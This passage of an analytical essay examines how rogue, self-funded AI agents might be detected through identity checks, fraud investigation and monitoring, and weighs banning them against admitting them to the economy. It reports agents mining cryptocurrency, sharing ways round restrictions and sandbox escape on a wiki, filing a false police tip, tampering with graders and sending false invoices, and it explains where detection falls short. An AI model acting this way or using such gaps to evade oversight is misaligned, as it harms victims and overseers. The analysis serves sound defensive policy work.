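and the mean time to the first discovery falls to about two and a half months. The true figure would be somewhat longer if the copies were so alike that investigators tended to discover all of them or none. Discovering one copy still leaves nine running unless the investigators can connect it to the rest, for example because one wallet paid for them all.

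Identity checks make the most difference to the honest renter. Suppose cloud companies check every month that a real person or business is behind each account, and that each check exposes 20% of the rogue agents that are still undiscovered. The honest renter's monthly chance of discovery becomes

$$1 - (0.95 \times 0.80) = 0.24$$

and its mean time to discovery drops from 20 months to about four. The fraud-funded renter's falls from four months to two and a half. The thief has no account to check, so its figure stays the same.

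If a single check when the account is opened turns away 80% of rogue agents, the average time before discovery is again four months, counting those turned away as zero. However, the agents that pass last an average of 20 months. After a year, 11% of all the agents that applied would be running undiscovered, compared with 4% under monthly checks.

Detection time also depends on how many renters are checked at all. If 40% of honest renters happen to use companies that make no checks, the average time to detection under monthly checks rises from about four months to more than ten, and unchecked agents account for most of that average.

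The checks would also flag many innocent customers. Suppose a cloud company has a million customers, including 100 rogue agents, and its monthly check wrongly flags one legitimate customer in 1,000. In the first month it flags 20 rogue agents and about 1,000 people and businesses, so fewer than 2% of the flagged accounts belong to rogue agents. Closing them all would do a great deal of damage to stop 20 agents that may be harming nobody. The company would do better to contact the flagged customers.

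Even a perfect identity check only shows that a real person is responsible for the account. A developer who set up an agent to run a news service and then lost interest would pass, although nobody supervises the agent anymore. Finding such an agent would also require checking whether the account holder still knows what the agent is doing and can stop it.

### Responding to damage or to foreignness

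Immunologists have long argued about a similar problem, which is how a body determines which of the things living in it to attack. From the 1950s, most held that the immune system attacks whatever is foreign to the body ("non-self") and spares the body's own cells ("self"). In the 1990s Polly Matzinger proposed instead that the immune system responds to alarm signals from the body's distressed or injured cells. *The danger model* (2002) summarises the idea as an immune system more concerned with things that do damage than with things that are foreign.

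The two theories make different predictions about how the body treats things that are foreign but harmless, and its own cells when they become dangerous. According to *The danger theory* (Pradeu and Cooper, 2012), Matzinger's model allows the body to tolerate a fetus or commensal bacteria and to attack its own dangerous cells. Human defences against rogue agents can work in either way. An identity check looks for foreignness, meaning an account with no legitimate person or business behind it, whereas a fraud investigation starts from damage.

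| Agent | Identity check | Response to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Has a responsible owner, harmless | No response | No response |
| Has a responsible owner, harmful | No response | Response |
| Has no owner, harmless | Response | No response |
| Has no owner, harmful | Response | Response |

A defence that responds only to harm misses the agent in the third row, the commensal or mutualist that nobody controls. Making the defence more sensitive would help detect agents that do a little harm, but not agents that haven't done any. *Immune Tolerance Regulation Is Critical to Immune Homeostasis* reports that, according to the theory, immune cells that meet a foreign substance without a danger signal become tolerant of it. A cloud company could become similarly tolerant if its monitoring software treated two years of uneventful use as evidence that an account was safe.

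The body mostly benefits from this tolerance, because constantly attacking gut bacteria would take a lot of resources and kill many useful ones. Tolerating a harmless rogue agent is riskier, because it may stay harmless only while crime is unprofitable. By the time it does enough damage to provoke a response, it may have many copies.

The immunologist Charles Janeway proposed a third kind of trigger, in which the immune system recognises molecular patterns that many microbes share and human cells lack. The closest equivalent for agents is a search for known fingerprints, such as phrases that a group of agents tends to repeat. This search can detect a harmless agent, but only if it resembles agents people have already seen.

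Pradeu and Cooper argue that Matzinger's theory defines "danger" poorly. A transplanted organ benefits the patient, yet the immune system often attacks it. Matzinger attributes this to damage from the surgery, which leaves it unclear what the danger is supposed to be. Allergies to harmless substances such as pollen are also hard to explain. It would be circular to answer that the immune system responds to pollen as if it were dangerous, because this assumes that whatever provokes a response must appear dangerous. Pradeu and Cooper think the theory is clearer and easier to test if it refers to damage to cells and tissues.

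*A Review on Immune-Inspired Node Fault Detection in Wireless Sensor Networks* reports that engineers who use danger theory to find faulty sensors have trouble separating danger from non-danger. People looking for harmful agents would have the same problem. A freelancer who loses work to a cheaper agent might well report it as harmful, even though its clients are delighted. If investigators acted only on complaints, they could spend their time on an unpopular mutualist while an agent that defrauded each victim of ten cents went unreported.

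### How people noticed the agents discovered so far

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes an agent, ROME, that tried to mine cryptocurrency while an Alibaba-affiliated team was training it to write and run code. The team first learned of this when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of rule violations from the training servers early one morning. The violations included attempts to reach the company's internal network and traffic that looked like mining. The team initially took this for an ordinary security problem, perhaps a wrong setting or an intruder.

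The alerts recurred at irregular intervals. The team then compared the alert times with ROME's training records and found that the suspicious traffic consistently occurred while the agent was using tools and running code. They found in the agent's logs that it had started the activity, which nobody had requested and the tasks didn't require. According to Axios, the researchers then tightened its restrictions and changed its training.

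Mining on stolen compute increased the team's computing costs, but the firewall raised the alarm before anyone queried a bill. It detected forbidden behaviour, which a defender can look for without waiting for damage or checking anyone's identity. The firewall showed only that something was wrong. The team also needed the agent's logs to establish that an AI was responsible, and it had them because it was running the agent.

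The agents on a German wiki went unidentified for longer. Seetharaman and Satter report in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that agents began using DseWiki, a site for programmers that anyone can edit, as a message board in May 2026. They shared answers to their tasks and ways round OpenAI's restrictions. A moderator began deleting their pages in June, but researchers searching the internet for unauthorised agents did not find the messages and work out what had written them until late August.

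Several clues revealed the agents. They posted faster than humans could and focused on the kind of technical questions that AI companies use to test models. They called themselves agents, and about half chose names that suggested a link to OpenAI. Much of the activity in the server logs came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees later visited the site repeatedly. None of these clues would have been conclusive alone. According to *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it.

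The number of agents is harder to determine. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages under 3,700 names over six weeks, but an agent could have used several names or shared one with other agents. OpenAI could check this against its own records, while outsiders had to rely on the messages.

Stopping the agents was apparently much easier than identifying them. Clark reports that activity fell sharply a day after OpenAI found out about it, probably because the company intervened. The moderator's deletions had not stopped the agents, which used other pages instead, because a moderator has no control over the machines that send the messages.

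After the report came out in September, volunteers began looking for more sites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the published data to an AI agent and had it search for the same odd names and repeated phrases. He and other volunteers traced likely activity to at least 14 websites. Most of these finds consist of a handful of posts, and many are unconfirmed. The volunteers could read the posts, but they could not connect most of the sites to any company and did not know who, if anyone, was running the agents.

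Many of the sites were obscure, such as a chemistry wiki that a high-school teacher set up in 2008 and a two-decade-old hobbyist site about text-editing software. Reuters contacted the owners of several sites, and none replied. If an owner has stopped looking at a site, the agents using it cause no inconvenience that anyone would report.

In the third case, the recipient did not notice the message. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. It falsely wrote that it might have information about a case. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam and never reached the police. The police found it in the site's records only after Anthropic told them about it.

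The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay of more than two months unacceptable. Their spam filter had prevented almost all the harm, which also removed the most likely reason for anyone to investigate. This fits the prediction that defences triggered by harm will miss agents that do very little harm.

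Anthropic could discover the tip because it keeps transcripts of what its models do. For an earlier investigation, it searched 481 million transcripts and found four models that had reached the open internet during tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. No police force or website owner could have made that search. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards* reports that Anthropic has since built tools to detect and block such behaviour automatically, and that they blocked every case in its October report. Blocking known cases is encouraging but doesn't show how many unknown ones the tools would miss.

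All these agents ran on systems their developers owned or paid for, apart from some on the volunteers' list whose origin is unknown. This probably makes discovery look easier than it would be with a self-funded rogue agent. Alibaba had both the firewall alerts and the agent's logs, and OpenAI could switch its agents off. With a rogue agent, investigators would have to get the equivalent records from several companies, possibly in several countries. But none of these agents rented anything, so none left the account and payment records that a paying agent would.

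The cases also provide little evidence about honest renters. All of them involved agents that broke rules or put false or unwanted material on other people's sites, and they are known because somebody eventually noticed. An agent that sold good work and followed every site's rules would not have drawn attention in these ways.

### Identity checks on compute and payments

Banks must generally identify their customers and can stop their transactions, but cloud companies usually have not had to identify theirs. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers and report any who train large AI models that could be used for cyberattacks. It had not finalized the rule by the middle of 2025. Many cloud companies make some checks anyway, mainly to avoid unpaid bills and abuse, but an honest renter that pays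 on time gives them no reason to worry about either.

Rules on cryptocurrency are stricter, though they apply mainly to companies that handle it for other people. Marino and Juels (2025) explain in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* that regulators concentrate on exchanges and companies that hold customers' keys, because a government can't order a decentralised network to stop a payment. Since the end of 2024, European Union rules have required companies that transfer cryptocurrency for customers to collect the sender's and recipient's names and pass them on. In the United States, the GENIUS Act of July 2025 requires issuers of dollar-linked coins to be able to freeze them when lawfully ordered to. Its main provisions take effect by January 2027.

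Marino and Juels think these controls leave considerable gaps, because some companies enforce them poorly and some countries barely regulate cryptocurrency. They point out that criminals still launder money through dollar-linked coins even though the issuers can freeze the coins.

Public payment records may lead investigators from the wallet of one copy of a rogue agent to other copies that it paid for, but they don't show whether a human or an AI made the payment. Marino and Juels therefore suggest adapting existing fraud-detection systems to recognise agents' behaviour. Those systems would still need to distinguish rogue agents from the growing number that people use legitimately.

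Researchers disagree about how much such controls could achieve. Some think that crime is hard to prevent but that buying compute is relatively easy to police. An agent needs a lot of compute to do a lot of work, and large purchases attract attention. For example, holding a model with five terabytes of weights in memory takes at least eight machines, each with eight high-end chips of 80 gigabytes. Relatively few companies rent out equipment on that scale, so governments could require all of them to know their customers. Sellers could also keep better track of where newer chips go as they replace the old ones.

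Others reply that very large numbers of untracked chips are already spread around the world, and that many sellers ask few questions. One sceptic had just rented 24 high-end chips without any identity check. Even if the United States and its allies imposed strict rules, other countries might keep looser ones to attract business. The sceptics also point out that governments have rarely eliminated hacker networks or insurgent groups completely, even with enormous effort.

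The sceptics accept that governments could keep rogue agents out of most of the world's chip supply and so limit how large they become. They doubt only that anyone could shut down every agent. Imperfect checks may be enough if they remove agents faster than the agents can replace themselves and if a few hundred scattered agents would be a nuisance rather than a disaster, but they are not enough if a single surviving agent could do catastrophic damage.

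How well these checks work also depends on the kind of agent they are meant to find. Rules for large rentals are best suited to agents that run their own copy of a powerful model. They would do very little to detect a personality self-replicator, because it would pay about as much rent as a small website, and there are millions of those. The company that provides its model would have a much better chance of recognising it.

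## Whether to admit lawful self-funded agents to the economy or bar them all

If investigators find an agent that nobody controls but that pays its bills and has harmed no one, somebody has to decide whether to shut it down. Dean Ball expects policymakers to favour banning all such agents, and argues in Hyperdimensional that this would mostly be a mistake. He thinks self-sovereign agents will exist even if the law forbids them, and that a total ban would deny them honest work and push them towards crime, much as the War on Drugs made the drug trade more harmful. He would let lawful agents do business, as long as others can identify them and cut off those that commit crimes.

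### Ball's identifier scheme

Under Ball's scheme, every agent and every person who uses one would have a unique, permanent identifier, like an American's Social Security number. If someone sent an agent to order a product, the seller could see whose agent it was and hold that person responsible for any misuse. If an agent with no human behind it committed a crime, companies could recognize it by its identifier, refuse to deal with it and freeze any assets they held for it.

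People could still post anonymously on social media, and a site could confirm that a human had written a post without learning which human. But nobody could anonymously rent large amounts of computing power or order synthetic DNA. Ball would also restrict what ownerless agents can do in the physical world, so that they couldn't, for example, buy up all the houses on his block and bulldoze them. He thinks nobody is close to building such a system, and that an effort led by the US government would probably fail, partly because Americans distrust federal identification schemes.

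Ball leaves open whether an identifier should belong to one running copy or to a whole model family. If it belongs to one copy, a blacklisted agent's lineage can start another copy with a clean record, which would cost only $2,000 in the earlier growth example. If it belongs to the family, the crimes of some copies could get every ownerless copy blacklisted worldwide. Ball expects AI agents to do most of the research at AI companies within a few years, and the threat of a family-wide blacklist would give those agents a reason to align their successors well.

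Penalising a whole model family for one agent's crime makes more sense when the model itself is the main cause than when the cause is an instruction in that agent's files. In the latter case, an honest copy could lose its business because of another agent's fraud, so it would have less reason to build a good reputation. Someone could also sabotage a rival's model by committing crimes with it.

The penalty would also have to depend on the rate of offending rather than the number of offenders. Suppose one model has a million ownerless copies and one in 10,000 commits fraud, while another has 1,000 copies and one in 20 does. The first has 100 fraudulent copies and the second has 50, so a limit of 75 would penalize only the first model, even though its copies offend far less often.

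Either version works only if sellers refuse agents that have no valid identifier, because an offender could otherwise stop using its own. Ball's scheme therefore needs much the same identity checks on buyers of compute as a ban would.

An agent's assets are harder to freeze when it holds the key to its own cryptocurrency. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* suggests researching spending limits and wallets that need a second signature from a human or a more trusted agent. Governments could require such a wallet for admission to the economy. This would restrain agents that want to trade openly, but not those willing to operate without permission.

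### Whether a ban would drive agents to crime

Qu and colleagues agree that governments and cloud companies can't completely prevent self-sovereign agents. Copies can run in several countries, and people who release an agent out of ideology or malice may not care about legal risk, so it is reasonable to expect at least a few such agents. One of Ball's readers objects that AI company employees call this outcome inevitable when they could stop endangering others themselves.

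Even if some of these agents are inevitable, laws could limit their number. Some fraud is inevitable too, but laws against it are still worth having because they reduce it. Qu and colleagues write that central control affects how common the agents are, but that even a few could matter, as early botnets (networks of hijacked computers) did.

Ball's next claim, that exclusion leads to crime, is less certain. An agent that can't legally do honest work might commit fraud, but it might also run out of money, or keep doing honest work while posing as a human. Running out of money seems most likely for agents like those tested so far, since most of them couldn't support themselves even when honest work was allowed. An agent can also commit fraud without being barred from honest work, as the Qwen agent in Bottleneck Labs' test did when it sent false invoices.

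A ban would push an agent into crime only if the agent prefers honest work to crime and crime to shutting down. A scrupulous agent would run out of money rather than commit crimes. An agent that cares only about profit would commit crimes under Ball's system too, whenever they paid better. Nobody knows how many agents would fall between these two types.

Ball's argument also concerns the share of agents that turn to crime, but the harm to victims depends on the number. Suppose that under a ban people launch 100 ownerless agents a month and 30 of them become criminals. If the law admitted such agents, people might launch 1,000 a month, and 50 would become criminals even if the share fell to 5%. With these invented shares, admission reduces the number of criminals only if launches increase less than sixfold. They could well increase more, because investors could then openly fund agents for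 profit.

The comparison with drugs has an important weakness. When a government bans a drug, people who still want it have to buy it from criminals, often at a high price. If it banned ownerless agents, clients could buy the same bug fixes from agents with owners, so there would be no profitable black market in bug fixes. A closer comparison may be with people who work without a permit, many of whom do ordinary jobs under someone else's name.

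The analogy works better for the effects of making a trade illegal. Neither side of a deal can safely go to court, and a client who hired a banned agent might not report its fraud for fear of getting into trouble. Sellers who are good at hiding also last longest. An agent that has learned to pass identity checks so it can write honest reports could use the same skill for fraud.

### How each policy could select the wrong agents

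A ban that removes agents regardless of their conduct could change which kinds survive. In the trade-off model of parasites, losing hosts faster for reasons unrelated to the parasite's harm favours higher virulence. Something similar can happen in the earlier growth example, where honest agents start 10 copies per 100 agents each month and lose 2% to removal, while fraudsters start 75 and, in one version, lose 70%. Suppose a ban gives every agent the same additional chance of removal.

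| Extra monthly chance of removal | Honest growth | Fraudulent growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 5% |
| 5% | 3.1% | 3.5% |
| 15% | −6.7% | 0.5% |
| 50% | −41% | −10% |

Without a ban, the honest lineage grows faster than the fraudulent one. A ban that adds a 5% chance of removal is enough to reverse this, because most of the fraudsters it catches would have lost their servers anyway. At 15%, the honest lineage dies out while the fraudulent one still grows slightly. Above about 17%, both shrink.

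This doesn't prove that a ban increases harm. In the table, even a weak ban makes the number of fraudsters grow more slowly, so there are fewer of them than without it, although they make up a larger share of the remaining agents. A real ban might also catch fraudsters more often than honest agents, because victims complain. A ban is more likely to increase harm if investigators have a fixed budget and spend it on harmless agents, because they could then remove fraudsters at a lower rate.

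Admission has a different weakness, which is that it may not reward agents for helping people. In Lo and Zhao's model, selection favours giving no help if people support agents regardless of their behaviour. Giving every agent an identifier that nobody checks would be support of this kind. Ball's blacklist is better because it makes access depend on conduct, but it treats all agents that aren't criminals alike. An agent therefore has a reason to avoid crimes that people are likely to detect, but no reason to spend resources on people who aren't its customers.

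Lo and Zhao's result doesn't show that people would check accurately enough, or that an admitted agent would become a mutualist if they did. Both models also describe change through survival and copying, but an agent that can read a new law might change its behaviour the same day.

### Giving agents something to lose

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that the law should let advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them. They are concerned with systems that match humans at most valuable work and could try to disempower humanity, but part of their argument also applies to weaker agents. The threat of further punishment hardly deters an AI that people will shut down whatever it does, but an AI that is allowed to keep what it earns has something to lose.

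They model the present situation as a game. If humans and AI leave each other alone, each side gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing, and if both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. A promise not to attack wouldn't help, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it.

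Courts can, however, enforce small deals, such as a new vaccine in exchange for computing time. In the model, each such trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking. Salib and Goldstein also cite a randomised trial in which Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace.

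The result depends on how long both sides expect to keep trading. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, meaning the lower value of later gains, and write that including it would generally just increase the number of trades needed. That is true only if the discount is small. If there is a chance $q$ that each trade is the last, the expected gain from trading is

$$\frac{3}{q}$$

which exceeds 5,000 only when $q$ is below 0.06%. Suppose an agent trades once a day and has a 2% chance of removal each month, like the honest agents in the growth example. Then $q$ is about 0.067% and the expected gain is about 4,500, so attacking would pay better however many trades were possible. The payoffs are arbitrary, so the exact threshold means little, but frequent removal of law-abiding agents would clearly weaken the incentive that the rights are supposed to create.

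Trade also depends on trust, because even when both sides would gain most from trading, a side that expects an attack does better to attack as well. Salib and Goldstein think that granting the rights would help build trust by signalling that people intend to cooperate.

Their proposal is stricter than Ball's in some ways. They would not give AI systems a right to copy or improve themselves, or to keep their activities private. A lineage that rents a server for a new copy whenever it has saved enough money would go beyond the rights they propose. They would also consider requiring AI systems to record how they use compute and to give regulators copies of their weights.

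Salib and Goldstein accept that rights could increase catastrophic risk if a moderately powerful AI used its earnings to become so powerful that it could attack with little loss to itself and no longer gained from trade. They think rights would more often reduce the risk, because in their model a moderately powerful AI without rights will almost certainly attack. Readers who doubt this will see less reason to grant the rights. Salib and Goldstein expect rights to make little difference to catastrophic risk from AI systems that people can easily control, so their argument gives only limited support for admitting today's agents.

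Qu and colleagues consider a more limited legal status meant to compensate victims. Courts could fine a self-sovereign agent, seize its funds or order it to stop, and the law could require it to carry insurance or post a bond that it would forfeit if it caused harm. None of this would imply that the agent had human-like rights.

A bond would make crime less attractive. In the earlier example, a false $247 invoice was worth sending if it raised the chance of removal by less than about 12 percentage points. If removal also meant losing a $10,000 bond, the limit would fall to about two points.

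An honest agent with a surplus of $200 a month would need more than four years to save for a $10,000 bond. An insurer or investor would probably have to provide the bond, and would then have its own reason to monitor the agent. The requirement would exclude many small honest agents and do nothing about agents that never applied for legal status.

### The case for a complete ban

Legal status for an agent could protect the people behind it from liability. Someone might set one up, take most of its profits and leave victims to sue a company with no money. To prevent this, Qu and colleagues would keep people liable if they materially enable an agent's deployment or benefit from it. That would help only if investigators could find those people and prove their connection to the agent.

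Pope Leo XIV made a similar objection on 30 October 2026, in a speech to AI experts at the Vatican. According to Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are ‘tools, not persons’*, he said that legal personhood could hide which humans are to blame and leave victims to deal with "a faceless entity". He wants the humans who create these systems to bear responsibility. His warning applies most directly to agents whose owners would like to avoid blame. If an agent has no traceable owner, its victims already have no human to hold responsible, and legal personhood might at least let them claim the agent's money. But more people might abandon their agents if they knew that this would let them avoid liability.

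AP's *Pope says most urgent challenge facing AI race* reports that the Pope thought the most urgent task was to find international institutions that can put ethical principles into practice. Ball also thinks the necessary institutions are missing. Admitting agents before building the means to identify them would be risky.

A second argument for a ban is that honest agents can accumulate money and copies, then stop being honest. Growing 8% a month, 100 agents would become about 10,000 in five years if they kept finding work. If they had been honest only for strategic reasons, they could all turn to crime once there were too many to stop. A ban enforced from the start would apply to fewer agents, with fewer loyal customers.

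Lawful agents would also take work from people. Agents with owners will do that anyway, but their profits go to someone who can spend them and pay tax on them. An ownerless agent can put its whole surplus into more copies, which compete for more jobs. Since agents with owners can do the same work at about the same cost, clients would lose little if the law allowed only those. I think this is the hardest point for Ball to answer.

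A ban would also be simpler to enforce. A cloud company would only need to determine whether a responsible person can stop the agent. Under Ball's scheme, someone would also have to judge how agents without such a person behave, and the agents might interfere with that judgment. Lo and Zhao report that in a 2026 OpenAI evaluation, about 1,200 agents spent much of their effort trying to understand, fool or tamper with the system that graded them.

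The simpler rule, barring all self-funded agents, also has a loophole, because people could lend their names to agents for a fee. But if those people were fully liable for whatever the agents did, they would have reason to charge a great deal or to supervise them.

A ban could cover only agents that nobody is responsible for. An agent could still do honest work, keep its earnings and pay its own bills as long as a person or company accepted liability for it and could shut it down. It would then be self-funded but no longer rogue. Ball would already require a responsible human for agents that operate construction equipment, and the same condition could apply to renting a server. This narrower ban would weaken Ball's claim that a ban pushes agents into crime, since a lawful agent could look for a sponsor instead. It would not satisfy an agent whose main aim was to avoid being shut down, or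 help one that nobody would sponsor.

### Current law and bills

American lawmakers have mostly tried to keep humans responsible for what AI systems do. Terjesen and Ryall report in *Why States Are Right To Reject AI Legal Personhood* (2026) that Idaho and Utah have passed laws declaring that AI systems are not legal persons, and that several other states are considering similar bills.

Ohio's House Bill 469 would prevent AI systems from owning property, leading a business or bearing liability, according to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025). Its sponsor, Thad Claggett, told Route Fifty that courts must hold the human responsible, rather than "some machine that somebody hid behind" (*What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*, 2025). A House committee heard testimony on the bill in October and November 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit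 legal personhood*.

A California law that Governor Newsom signed in October 2025 prevents people who develop, alter or use AI from escaping liability by arguing that it acted autonomously, according to EIN Presswire's *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California’s leadership in protecting children*. In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) says that both the builders of agents and the businesses that run them could face civil and criminal liability when their agents hack something. The law firm also notes that one major AI provider's contracts make business customers solely responsible for its AI's mistakes.

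Delaware is considering a draft bill that comes much closer to limited legal personality. It would create companies that an AI agent runs from day to day. Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, says such a company could sign contracts, own property and be sued, within a supervised trial. According to WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*, each company would have one member, a person or an organisation, who must make sure it has enough capital. The agent would have to keep a log of its activities. The member would not be liable for the company's debts unless the company had too little capital or the member used it for fraud or other crimes. Organisations would have 30 months to apply for the trial, and lawmakers are due to consider the bill in January 2027.

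The law professor David Hoffman worries that the proposal would outsource liability. Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, replies that the state is trying to define where liability lies. Victims' protection would depend largely on how much capital the company must hold. If it had $50,000 and caused $2 million of damage, most of the victims' loss could go uncompensated even though the member had followed the rules.

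The Delaware bill would not admit truly ownerless agents, because every company needs a member. Laws that deny AI personhood don't by themselves stop such agents from running, and laws that hold developers or users liable help a victim only if there is someone to sue. Seán Boddy of Harvard Law School and colleagues, quoted in Legal Theory Blog's *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest* (2026), say there may be no one to sue because the person behind an agent is hidden or, more worryingly, because nobody is behind it. A developer might still be liable for an agent it released and abandoned. But if an unknown person started the agent on a downloaded model, a court might be able to reach only the agent's server and whatever money someone can freeze.
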